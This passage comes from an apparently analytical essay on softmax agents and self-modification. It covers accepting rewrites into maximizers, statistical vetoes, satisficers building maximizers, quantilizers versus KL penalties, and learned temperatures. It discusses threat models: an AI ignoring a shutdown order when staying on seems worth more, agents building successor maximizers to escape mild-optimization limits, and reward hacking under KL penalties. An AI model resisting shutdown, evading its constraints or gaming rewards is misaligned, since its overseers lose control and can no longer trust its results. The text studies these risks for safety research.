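Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives a reply that does apply. In his example, someone can take either $100 or a prize that depends on whether a given 500-digit number is prime. They could also try to test the number, look for a better test, or buy a book of algorithms, and they may not know how well any of these would work. Lipman adds each way of resolving the uncertainty to the list of options, then adds ways of resolving the uncertainty about *those*, and proves that the process eventually reaches a list that needs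 no more additions. The agent picks whatever seems best to it from that list. It doesn't have to go through the infinite process, which is only the theorist's way of describing its situation.

This shows that an agent can consistently choose how much to think, but it may still choose badly, because the option that seems best may be a poor one. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that such a list is nothing like the problems that agents with limited minds face. He also points out that each further level of deliberation takes much more effort than the last, while the benefits soon shrink.

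Thorstad's second point suggests that the regress does little harm here. The agent that loses 0.2 per unit of precision does best at a precision of 1.57, but anything between 1.3 and 2 leaves it within 0.02 of its best score. It therefore has little to gain from working out the exact figure, and even less from working out how carefully to do so.

A common shortcut is to look only one step ahead. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives the rule as deliberating only while the expected improvement from one more unit exceeds its cost. The rule works for A, B and C, where each unit of precision helps less than the one before. It fails for the 401 options of which one is worth 3 and the rest nothing. The first unit of precision adds only 0.136 to expected utility, less than its cost of 0.2, so the agent would stop at once with almost nothing, although a precision of 3.25 would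 give it a net expected utility of 2.28. Comparing a few widely spaced settings is safer. An agent that compared only 0, 2 and 4 would choose 4, for a net expected utility of 2.19.

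## When the decision to change temperature is itself random

An agent that would lose by becoming a maximizer has a reason to refuse the change. But a softmax agent sometimes takes the worse of two options. If its temperature also governs decisions about its own program, it will sometimes refuse a rewrite it wants or accept one it doesn't.

### A single offer

Suppose the agent with T = 1 receives one offer to become a maximizer for all its later choices, and answers by softmax. If n choices remain and the rewrite would gain it g per choice, it accepts with probability

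1 / (1 + exp(−ng/T))

If the randomness is error, g is 0.365. The agent accepts with probability 0.59 if one choice remains, which is only slightly better than chance, and 0.97 if ten do. If it refuses by mistake and the offer comes again, it will probably accept the second time. With ten choices remaining, it would refuse twice in a row less than once in a thousand times.

An agent that values its randomness loses 0.349 per choice by becoming a maximizer. With ten choices remaining, it accepts the rewrite with probability 0.03. The loss of 0.349 is ln(1/0.705), so the odds of accepting are 0.705 to the power 10, or about 0.031, which is also the probability that the unmodified agent would pick A ten times in a row. Agents that hedge or save effort lose the same 0.349 if the rewrite leaves their doubts or the effort of thinking unchanged, so they accept equally often.

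Accepting isn't always a mistake by the agent's own standard. An agent that values variety may want it in this decision too, in which case a 3% chance of accepting is exactly what it wants. Receiving the offer raises its score slightly, by 0.030. But for a hedging agent that judges each answer by its guarantee, accepting is a mistake.

The number of ways to accept also matters, because softmax gives every option some weight. The probability that the agent picks a program that would turn it into a maximizer rises from 0.03 with one such program to 0.23 with ten and 0.97 with a thousand. An agent that can write any program has far more than a thousand programs to choose from, so it would be unwise to choose among them all by softmax at T = 1. A cautious default makes acceptance less likely. If an effort-saving agent would decline 99 times in 100 without thinking, it accepts the single offer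 only about three times in ten thousand.

### Repeated offers

If the rewrite is irreversible, the agent only has to accept it once. Suppose the agent that values its randomness receives a hundred offers, each with ten choices remaining. The probability that it has accepted by the end is

1 − (1 − 0.0296)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average it accepts at about the 34th offer.

A short test could easily miss this. The agent declines ten offers in a row with probability 0.74, so a tester who made only ten would probably conclude that it was safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a similar problem with language models, which may answer safely throughout a small trial but reveal dangerous information when they receive billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, and use the highest of these probabilities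 to forecast how the model will behave over up to a thousand times as many queries.

The result for a hundred offers depends heavily on how many choices remain.

| Choices remaining at each offer | Error: accepts one offer | Valued randomness: accepts one offer | Valued randomness: accepts at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | over 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.15 | over 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
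| 20 | 0.9993 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.99998 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

An agent that values its randomness is roughly half as likely to accept a given offer for every two additional choices it has left to make. So an agent that looks far ahead may be safe in practice, although it would still eventually accept if it received enough offers.

The model assumes that ten choices always remain, however many the agent has already made. This fits an agent that lives indefinitely but counts each choice as worth 0.9 times the one before, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. It doesn't fit an agent with a fixed lifetime. If such an agent receives an offer before every choice, it accepts at some point with probability 0.87, even if its life is very long. But the probability that it accepts while more than ten choices remain is only 0.07, so most of the risk comes near the end, when accepting can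 affect only a few choices.

The model also assumes that the agent ignores later offers when it answers the present one. The standard way to drop this assumption comes from McKelvey and Palfrey, who study games played in sequence by players who choose by a logit rule and expect others to do the same. Applied to one agent over time, this means that the agent allows for its own later lapses. Suppose it discounts by 0.9, receives an offer before every choice, and regards any acceptance as a mistake. Let a be its probability of accepting and D the loss it expects if it declines now, because it may accept later. Accepting now loses 3.49, so

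D = 0.9 × (3.49a + (1 − a)D)

a = 1 / (1 + exp(3.49 − D))

The solution is a ≈ 0.26 and D ≈ 2.45, so an agent that foresees its lapses accepts about nine times as often as one that ignores them. The agent that foresees them gains little by declining now, because it expects to accept soon anyway.

If the agent also wants variety in its answer to the offer, foresight instead lowers its probability of accepting slightly, from 0.030 to 0.024, because declining keeps open the option of accepting later, which this agent values. Over a hundred offers, its probability of accepting at some point is still 0.91.

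### Why becoming a maximizer is a trap

An agent at T = 1 can become a maximizer by chance, but it can't change back that way. At zero temperature, an agent never takes the worse of two options, so it would never accept an offer to raise its temperature to 1 if that would lower its expected utility from 3 to 2.635.

A rewrite that makes the agent deterministic can leave it stuck that way only if the rewrite also stops it from valuing entropy. If the agent still scored its options by expected utility plus entropy, it would prefer its old temperature, and because it no longer chose randomly, it would be certain to return to that temperature at the first opportunity.

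Agents that explore face a similar risk. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study learning agents that explore enough to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. They prove that such an agent will eventually cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it, unless it can secure nearly maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. A softmax agent need not explore this much, but if it has a constant chance of accepting a repeated, irreversible offer, it will eventually accept. In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant notes that an agent that keeps exploring without a reset button will sometimes take irreversible actions, such as shutting itself off.

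Suppose instead that the lowest available temperature is above zero, and that the agent randomly receives offers to cool and to heat up. For example, an agent might have a temperature of either 1 or 0.5, and a taste for variety that changes with its temperature. It prefers whichever temperature it currently has. With ten choices remaining, it accepts an offer to cool from 1 to 0.5 with probability 0.28, and an offer to heat up from 0.5 to 1 with probability 0.19. If the two offers are equally frequent, it spends about 60% of its time at 0.5, because it is less likely to leave that temperature than to leave 1.

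The difference is much larger if the lower temperature is 0.1. The warm agent still accepts about 3% of offers to cool, but the cold one accepts only about two in ten trillion offers to heat up. The cold agent can still warm up, but it is very unlikely ever to do so.

These calculations are a simple case of a general tendency for randomly changing systems to spend more time in the states they leave slowly. *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states* (Calvert and Randall, 2023) explains why many systems behave this way. With two states and equally frequent offers, the share of time in each state is exactly proportional to the average time the system takes to leave it. With more states the rule can fail, because the share also depends on how often the other states lead into each one. The theory assumes that the system can get from any state to any other, so it applies to a lowest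 temperature of 0.1 but not to complete cooling.

Offers to cool in small steps can bring the agent to zero temperature sooner than offers to cool all at once. The agent with a taste for variety loses only 0.002 per choice by cooling from T = 1 to 0.9, so with ten choices remaining it accepts that step with probability 0.49. The step also weakens its taste for variety, and it judges the next step by that weaker taste. If it receives only offers to cool by 0.1, it reaches zero after about 21 offers on average, compared with 34 if each offer is to become a maximizer at once. At every stage it prefers to stay as it is, but too weakly to affect its answer much.

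If the agent also receives offers to raise its temperature by 0.1, its temperature moves in both directions and takes longer to reach zero. At low temperatures the agent is still more likely to accept a step down than a step up, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.43 at T = 0.2. At T = 0.1 it accepts the last step to zero about half the time, and it can't return from there by chance.

### Errors of bounded size

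Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask how much an imperfect agent could lose by modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues had found self-modification harmless for a realistic agent that starts out optimal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak use the same model but allow the agent to choose actions slightly worse than the best available.

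They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its expected utility, counting all its discounted future utility, is at most ε below the best it could get. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the most an agent can get is 1/(1 − γ). They prove that if the agent is an ε-optimizer at the start, then by step t its modifications may lower its expected future utility, compared with keeping its original policy, by as much as

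min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

To prove this, suppose the agent loses δ from step t onwards. That loss is γᵗ⁻¹δ when discounted to the first step. An ε-optimizer can have a discounted loss of at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The agent also can't lose more than the total available, which gives the second term.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the total reward available is 10, so the agent starts within 1% of the best. The bound on its loss is 0.29 by step 11, about 1 by step 23, and the full 10 from step 45 on. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent whose loss almost reaches the bound. With these values, that agent would take the best action for 44 steps, rewriting itself at each one, and then take a worthless action forever. Seen from the first step, everything after step 44 is worth about 0.097, so losing all of it is still an error of less than 0.1.

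Heavier discounting makes this happen sooner. With γ = 0.5, the agent could lose everything from step 6 onward. If the agent really cares less about the future, it has lost little by its own standard. But designers often add discounting only to make calculations manageable, and they may care about step 45 as much as step 1.

Tětek and colleagues assume that an unmodified agent stays within ε of the best in every situation it could reach. A modified agent has to meet this standard only at the start, since its later policies may be worse. But a fixed policy that met the standard only at the start could also act well for 44 steps and badly afterwards. Self-modification is therefore dangerous because it can remove the original program's guarantee about later behaviour.

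Errors of knowledge don't grow this way. Suppose an agent always takes the action it considers best, but its utility for each step is wrong by up to 0.01. With γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10 from any step onwards, however often it has modified itself. If instead it has slightly wrong beliefs about the effects of its actions, or discounts the future too heavily, its loss may be larger but still has a limit that doesn't rise with time. Such an agent never replaces its policy with one it considers worse, so its modifications do no more harm than its mistaken knowledge would have done anyway.

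Tětek and colleagues give a worst-case result, and they say that not every such agent will do this badly. The result also doesn't apply directly to softmax. An ε-optimizer can make errors smaller than ε any number of times but never larger ones, while a softmax agent can make errors of any size but rarely makes large ones. With ε = 0.1, an ε-optimizer that values its randomness would always refuse to become a maximizer at a loss of 3.49, but it might accept every small reduction in temperature with a loss below 0.1. A softmax agent could accept or refuse either kind of change.

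They leave random errors to future work and suggest information-theoretic bounded rationality, the theory behind the account on which randomness saves effort, as one possible model. They also ask whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In the example with repeated offers, such an agent is less reluctant because it expects to accept eventually. They also note that an agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

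### Taking the decision away from the noise

Later theories of repeated self-modification usually test each new version before the agent adopts it and limit how often the test can wrongly approve a change, rather than deriving errors from the way the agent chooses. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the change is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the k-th test's error probability to, for example, 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These limits add up to 0.05 over an unlimited number of tests, so the chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't improve the program is at most 0.05.

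An agent that values its randomness could use the same schedule. It would keep T = 1 for ordinary choices but lower the temperature at which it answers offers to become a maximizer, from 0.95 for the first offer to 0.29 for the hundredth. Its chance of ever accepting would then stay below 0.05, as long as ten choices always remain. So an agent may have a good reason to lower its temperature for one kind of decision to keep its randomness in all the others. The agent that foresees its lapses would adopt this rule with probability 0.93 if someone proposed the rule before the first offer to become a maximizer. It might still reject the rule by mistake, because it would make that decision at T = 1.

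A veto outside the agent avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues bar the agent from rewriting the test, its data or the record of past tests. In one of their experiments, a program repeatedly considered changing the settings of a numerical integration method. When it relied on a quick check of eight tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. When changes also had to pass a further test, no run did, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. But at a stricter accuracy target, the quick check made no such errors either, and a simpler test with a fixed 5% error rate did as well as the schedule of shrinking error rates.

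*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools while the language model stays the same. It also adds up the chances of error over all the steps, and its bound holds even if later changes depend on earlier ones.

Tests like these can slow down an agent that has good reason to cool. If its randomness is error, the agent would gain 0.365 per choice by becoming a maximizer at T = 1, but only 0.018 at T = 0.25. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give, the first change needs about 1,600 paired comparisons to have a 90% chance of passing a test with an error rate of 0.025, while the second needs about 660,000. A strict test might therefore leave the agent slightly random because the last improvement is too small to confirm.

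Making the change temporary is another safeguard. Suppose the agent that values its randomness receives an offer before every choice, and each time it accepts, it becomes a maximizer for ten choices before its temperature automatically returns to 1. It then spends about 23% of its time as a maximizer instead of eventually becoming one permanently. The reversal has to be automatic or controlled by someone else, because a maximizer that cares only about expected utility wouldn't choose it.

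Limiting the size of changes would help keep small steps from adding up to a large change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes that a self-modifying system should make each change to its goals smaller than the last by some constant factor, at least on average. If an agent with a temperature of 1 applied this rule strictly to its temperature, with a first step of 0.1 and each later step half the one before, its temperature could never fall below 0.8. In the simplest version of the proposal, the system can't modify the rule itself.

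No veto can be perfect if the agent may propose any program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. A test that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of tosses and follow the more likely verdict. An agent that only wants to keep its temperature doesn't need a perfect test. It could veto every rewrite, but it would then also refuse useful changes, such as a faster program that makes the same choices.

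The veto must also be based on what the agent actually values. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. The same thing happens when an agent that values variety lowers its temperature under a veto based only on expected utility. Each step towards complete cooling raises expected utility and so passes the veto, while the agent's score by its original standard falls.

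## Whether a soft optimizer would build a maximizer

An agent that refuses to lower its own temperature might still write a separate program that always takes the best option, and let that program act for it. This matters most for soft optimizers, agents designed not to push their objective as far as they can. A soft optimizer that builds a maximizer defeats the purpose of its design, even if its own program never changes.

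### Why a satisficer has no objection

Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, may have reason to turn itself into a maximizer. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its threshold is 9, so a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough. It could work out a detailed plan for making them, or it could become a maximizer first and plan afterwards. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so it can be expected to do at least as well as the satisficer. If the satisficer's own plan would reach the threshold, becoming a maximizer would too, and this may be simpler for an agent that can edit its program. Armstrong allows an exception when other agents punish maximizers.

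This shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it must. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example where it must. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because they meet her threshold, so she expects an average of 8.5, which is below it. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and average 9, which meets the threshold, so she rewrites herself as one. Another commenter pointed out that she wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose her whole strategy before the toss. But she would then still be acting like a maximizer.

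The article *Mild optimization* explains the weakness by saying that satisficers are reflectively consistent, because they approve of their own way of thinking, but not reflectively stable, because they also approve of other ways of thinking. Armstrong later denied that they are even consistent, since a satisficer in a position like Sally's prefers to be something else.

The article also warns that a sufficiently capable agent that wants to limit its own effort may decide that the easiest course is to build an AI that optimizes hard. A workable definition of mildness therefore has to count that AI's optimization as well as the agent's own.

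An excerpt from the forum discussion *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?* claims more broadly that any advanced AI would make more progress towards its goals by becoming a maximizer. It lists three exceptions: the AI might have a goal of not being a maximizer, have a goal of not modifying itself, or expect other powerful agents to treat it better if it isn't a maximizer. An agent with a goal of not modifying itself could still build a separate maximizer without changing its own code.

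### An agent that would refuse

Six years later, Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) gave a counterexample to the idea that every agent drifts towards maximizing. Its agents aim to keep their expected utility within a certain range. A satisficer can accept a maximizer because it has no objection to getting more expected utility than it needs, but these agents do object to exceeding their upper limit.

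Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants to average between 4 and 6. One action, picked at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two. A maximizer would average 8.33, which is too high. Choosing at random averages 5, which is acceptable. Always taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0 also averages 5, although these preferences are circular. If the agent instead ranked the three actions in a fixed order and always took the higher-ranked one available, the closest it could come would be 3.33 or 6.67. Maximizing a utility function that strictly ranks the actions therefore can't give the agent an average between 4 and 6.

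Armstrong doesn't present the design as safe. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), a companion post, notes that such an agent could still turn itself into a maximizer of some other utility function, such as one that is 1 when the original utility is on target and 0 otherwise. It could also mix an extreme plan with deliberate waste. With options A, B and C, suppose the agent wants an expected utility between 2.5 and 2.7, a range that includes the softmax value at T = 1. It could build a maximizer with probability 0.85 and otherwise take C, for an average of 2.55, so the upper limit would prevent a maximizer only 15% of the time.

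### Whether the entropy bonus covers the successor

A softmax agent that values variety has a clearer reason than a satisficer to object to maximizers, because a maximizer's choices have no entropy. But this is a reason not to build one only if the agent's entropy bonus covers its successor's choices.

Suppose the agent at T = 1 can build a machine that will take A at every later choice. If the bonus applies to the machine's choices, the agent scores 3 per choice instead of 3.349, so it declines to build the machine. It would get the same score of 3 if it lowered its own temperature to zero.

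If the machine counts as part of the environment, the agent gives up nothing, provided it still has actions of its own. Suppose it still has three buttons, which no longer affect anything. Pressing them at random earns the maximum entropy of 1.099, and the machine yields a reward of 3, so the agent's score rises to 4.099. The agent has kept its temperature and become more random, but its randomness no longer affects what happens.

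The usual formula for the bonus leaves this gap open. Pitis, for example, counts the entropy of the agent's own choices and treats the environment's behaviour as chance. To close it, a designer would have to specify which machines count as successors, which is difficult. *Mild optimization* gives the example of a thermostat, which forces one part of the world to a particular temperature. If devices like this don't count as added optimization, an agent could build many things that fall short of a full successor but do much of what one would do.

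The other accounts of randomness also lead to different answers. The table shows what each agent gains or loses per choice if the machine always takes A.

| Why the agent is random | Condition | Change in score per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Error | None | +0.365 |
| Passing tastes | The machine can't detect them | −0.349 |
| Taste for variety | The bonus covers the machine | −0.349 |
| Taste for variety | The machine is part of the environment | +0.750 |
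| Hedging | The agent's doubts apply to the machine's choices | −0.349 |
| Saved effort | The machine does the thinking for free | +0.750 |

*Mild optimization* describes a lazy agent, which chooses imprecisely to save effort. A machine that made its choices for it would remove its only reason to be imprecise. An agent whose tastes change from moment to moment would be indifferent to a machine that could detect them, since the machine would make the same choices as the agent.

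### How much the bonus can outweigh

Even a bonus that covers the successor has a limit. The entropy of a choice among n options is at most ln n, so if each choice counts γ times as much as the one before, the bonus can never total more than

T ln n × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = T ln n / (1 − γ)

With three options, T = 1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 1.099 × 10, or about 11 units. The agent would therefore benefit from building any successor that adds more than 11 units of utility in total.

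A machine that always takes A adds 3.65 units but loses 7.14 units of entropy, so the agent does better without it. But a successor may be able to do things the agent can't. If it could earn 5 per choice, building it would be worth 50 in total, compared with 33.49 for not building it. A softmax agent would then decline to build it about once in 15 million times.

Adding options raises the limit on the bonus only slowly. With a thousand options instead of three, the bonus could total about 69 units. Raising the temperature increases the limit faster but makes the agent much less useful. An agent with three options would need a temperature of at least 91 before the bonus could outweigh a gain of 1,000 units, and at that temperature it would pick A only 34% of the time.

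The objection also weakens as the stakes rise. If A, B and C were worth 30, 20 and 0, the agent at T = 1 would already choose A almost every time. Letting a maximizer choose would lower its score by only about 0.00005 per choice, so even a slight convenience would be enough to make it delegate.

### Softmax and the standard arguments about risk

Commenters on the forum post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* disagreed about whether softmax changes the case for worrying about powerful AI. One argued that an AI that doesn't at least approximate argmax would lose to one that does in a fair fight, such as economic competition from equal resources. Another replied that nobody will build useful advanced AI on argmax, because estimates of far-future value are so uncertain that always taking the highest one mostly selects for errors. Proper ways of handling the uncertainty, this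 commenter argued, look more like softmax. The same commenter thought that the standard argument that argmax magnifies a slight flaw in the utility function into a disaster rests on a misunderstanding, and that plans for the far future would instead converge on keeping options open, whatever the utility function.

The other side asked which arguments about argmax fail for softmax. It gave the example of an AI with a flawed utility function whose operators order it to shut down. If the AI expects vastly more utility from staying on, a softmax agent will also ignore the order with probability close to 1. The defender of softmax answered that this example assumes the designers have already failed, whereas the argument at issue was about small flaws. The other side still couldn't see why that argument would fail with "softmax" in place of "argmax".

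The formula supports the questioner's point about shutdown. If staying on is better than shutting down by ten times the temperature, the AI obeys a shutdown command about once in 22,000 times. Randomness would make it obey reliably only if the temperature were so high that it did everything else badly.

Softmax does help with errors, though less than its defender suggested. If an agent chooses among a million equally good plans, and its estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, argmax picks a plan overrated by about 4.9 on average. Softmax picks one overrated by about 1 at T = 1 and about 2 at T = 0.5. So softmax also favours overrated plans, and more strongly at lower temperatures. The post's author objected to any search over the whole space of plans, and reported usually considering at most three when planning something. That objection applies to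 softmax too if the agent has to score every plan before choosing.

### Two limits on an unlikely action

Another approach starts from a default distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action, and limits how far the agent may depart from it. Suppose the default probability of building a maximizer is one in a million.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how much more likely an agent is to take any action than the default would be. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how it works. The agent ranks its actions by expected utility, keeps the top 1%, for example, as measured by default probability, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its default probability. The actions it keeps have a combined default probability of 0.01, so each becomes 100 times as likely as before. *How useful is quantilization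 for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the general rule that an agent drawing from the top fraction q never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the default would. If the default would build a maximizer with a probability of at most one in a million, this quantilizer would build one with a probability of at most one in ten thousand, however much utility it expects from doing so.

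A softmax agent that pays a penalty of T per nat of KL divergence from the same default has no such limit. It multiplies the default odds of an action by exp(g/T), where g is how much better the action is than the alternatives, taken here to be equally good. The odds become even when

g = T ln 999,999 ≈ 13.8T

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the default as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Enough reward can therefore overcome any prior above zero. In a quantilizer, reward can multiply an action's probability by at most 100.

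| Gain from the action | Quantilizer (top 1%) | KL-penalized softmax agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1T | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |
| 4.6T | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10T | 0.0001 | 0.022 |
| 13.8T | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 20T | 0.0001 | 0.998 |

The softmax agent is the safer of the two for gains below 4.6T, but it quickly becomes far more dangerous as gains rise above that. Building a maximizer will probably bring a large gain, because the agent departs from its default once and benefits at every later choice. Suppose its ordinary default is the even lottery over A, B and C, which gives it a score of 2.250 per choice at T = 1. After building the maximizer, it can follow its default without penalty while the maximizer earns 3 per choice, so it gains 0.750 per choice. If it has one opportunity to build the maximizer and ten choices remain, the probability that it does so is 0.002. If thirty remain, the probability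 is 0.9998.

### Restoring a cap

Bounded utility also limits the softmax agent. If the best and worst possible utilities differ by R, the agent can take any action at most exp(R/T) times as often as its default would. With utilities between 0 and 3 and T = 1, this factor is about 20, so an action that the default would take once in a million times is taken by the agent at most about twice in 100,000. This limit is tighter than the quantilizer's. The two limits are equal when R is 4.6T.

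However, the bound has to cover everything an action can lead to. With a discount factor of 0.9, utilities between 0 and 3 per choice can add up to 30. The factor is then exp(30), or about ten trillion, so the bound offers no protection. To bring the factor back down to 100, the agent would need a temperature of about 6.5, at which it would pick A only 40% of the time in a single choice.

With unbounded utility, the KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose that under the default the chance of a reward above x is 1/x², for any x above 1, so the average reward is 2. An agent could raise the chance of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. Its average reward would rise to 22, while its KL divergence from the default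 would be only about 0.00015 nats. By aiming at still rarer rewards, it could make the average arbitrarily high and the penalty arbitrarily small. With such rewards, the weights in the softmax formula add up to infinity at every temperature, so the agent has no best policy.

If those extreme rewards are errors, the agent collects enormous reward while doing no more good than the default. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested, which score the output of language models, seemed to have light tails, though they warn that future rewards may not. They say a bounded reward prevents the problem, but the bound must apply to each outcome. If it applies only to the average, the agent can still reach the bound through rare, enormous errors.

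MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. This may be because each separate draw can multiply the chance of an unlikely action. Suppose building a maximizer takes three steps, each with a default probability of one in a hundred. An agent that draws from the top 1% of whole plans has at most a one in ten thousand chance of building one. An agent that draws from the top 1% separately at each step could take all three steps with certainty.

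The cap also doesn't guarantee any level of performance. In three simulated tasks, Carey compared quantilizers with agents trained to maximize a flawed reward. The quantilizers scored higher on the true reward in all three, but they clearly beat simple imitation of human players in only one.

### What the default must already exclude

Both designs depend on the default. A quantilizer with a one in ten thousand chance of building a maximizer at each decision has a 63% chance of having built one after ten thousand decisions, much as a softmax agent eventually accepts a repeated offer by chance. Being more selective increases the risk. If the agent drew from the top 0.01% instead of the top 1%, the limit on its chance per decision would rise from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that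 it becomes more powerful than its default. In one example from the post, the default is a language model prompted to write as a good person would. Selecting harder then makes the chosen text more likely to come from something unusual, such as an imitation of a deceptive AI pretending to be a good person.

The only complete protection is a default probability of zero, since neither design can raise a zero probability. But an imitation of human behaviour rarely rules anything out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a default that predicts what trusted people would do by weighing every computable explanation of their past behaviour. In a new situation, such a predictor gives some probability to people following a simple new rule, such as "maximize reward". They prove that once something unprecedented happens, an agent can switch to a nearly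 optimal policy, and that the KL penalty for switching depends on how simple the event and the goal are, not on how safely the people behaved. More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Their experiment shows a similar one-time switch. A language model played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from its original behaviour was limited to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the limit, but after them the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. An automated judge preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons. Cohen and colleagues had first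 tried a fixed penalty per word fragment, as is common in practice, but once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty no longer constrained it. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

As a remedy, they propose a more pessimistic default, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among them and assigns zero probability to building a maximizer, the default does too, and no amount of utility will make the agent build one. They knew of no practical way to compute such a default.

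It would also protect only against actions the trusted people never take. Programmers routinely write software that searches for the best option, so a default that copied them faithfully would give building a maximizer a probability well above one in a million.

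## Systems that adjust their own randomness

Some AI systems already have randomness that changes as they learn or run. Usually a training rule makes the change and the system doesn't choose it, but these cases still help show which objectives lower an agent's temperature and which keep it from falling.

### Learned temperatures in reinforcement learning

Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement-learning method for agents that control continuous movements, such as those of a robot's joints. It gives the agent an entropy bonus scaled by a temperature. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) made the algorithm adjust the temperature during training. They did this because a badly chosen temperature can ruin performance, and the right value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the agent improves.

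Their agent maximizes its return under the constraint that its average entropy H must not fall below a target chosen by the designers. At each training step the temperature changes by roughly

λ × (target − H)

where λ is a small step size. If the agent is less random than the target, its temperature rises, and if it is more random, its temperature falls.

Suppose an agent choosing among A, B and C adjusts its temperature to keep its entropy at 0.714 nats. If, early in training, it estimates their values at 0.3, 0.2 and 0, its temperature settles at 0.1. As the estimates grow to 3, 2 and 0, the temperature rises to 1, and the agent takes A 70.5% of the time throughout. A learned temperature can therefore rise tenfold without the agent becoming any more random.

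Haarnoja and colleagues note that when an agent can see the full state, the policy with the highest return is deterministic, so they expected the agent's entropy to sit at the minimum they allowed. During training, the agent acts like one that prefers variety, but its designers set the strength of that preference, largely to make it explore. When they tested the trained agents, they used the average action instead of a random draw, which amounts to lowering the temperature to zero.

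The randomness may also have helped a four-legged robot handle conditions it hadn't trained on. After about two hours of training on flat ground, it could walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps. Haarnoja and colleagues credit the entropy bonus for this, although they didn't test a robot trained without it.

*Meta-SAC* (Wang and Ni, 2020) replaced the entropy target with a rule that adjusts the temperature to increase return. The method trains the policy for one step at the current temperature, then estimates how a slightly different temperature would have changed the new policy's value with its random draws switched off. It moves the temperature in the direction that would have raised that value. Wang and Ni compared the method with soft actor-critic on four simulated walking and running tasks. Soft actor-critic's temperature changed little and soon levelled off, while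 Meta-SAC's varied much more and came close to zero late in training. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, Meta-SAC's final return was 10% higher than that of any other method they tried. On the other three, it did about as well as soft actor-critic.

This only roughly matches what the error account predicts for an agent that has finished exploring. The value estimates still included the entropy bonus, because leaving it out made the results worse. The method also switched off the random draws before scoring the policy, so it never directly penalized the agent for acting randomly. It lowered the temperature when the bonus was pulling the agent's average action away from the best one.

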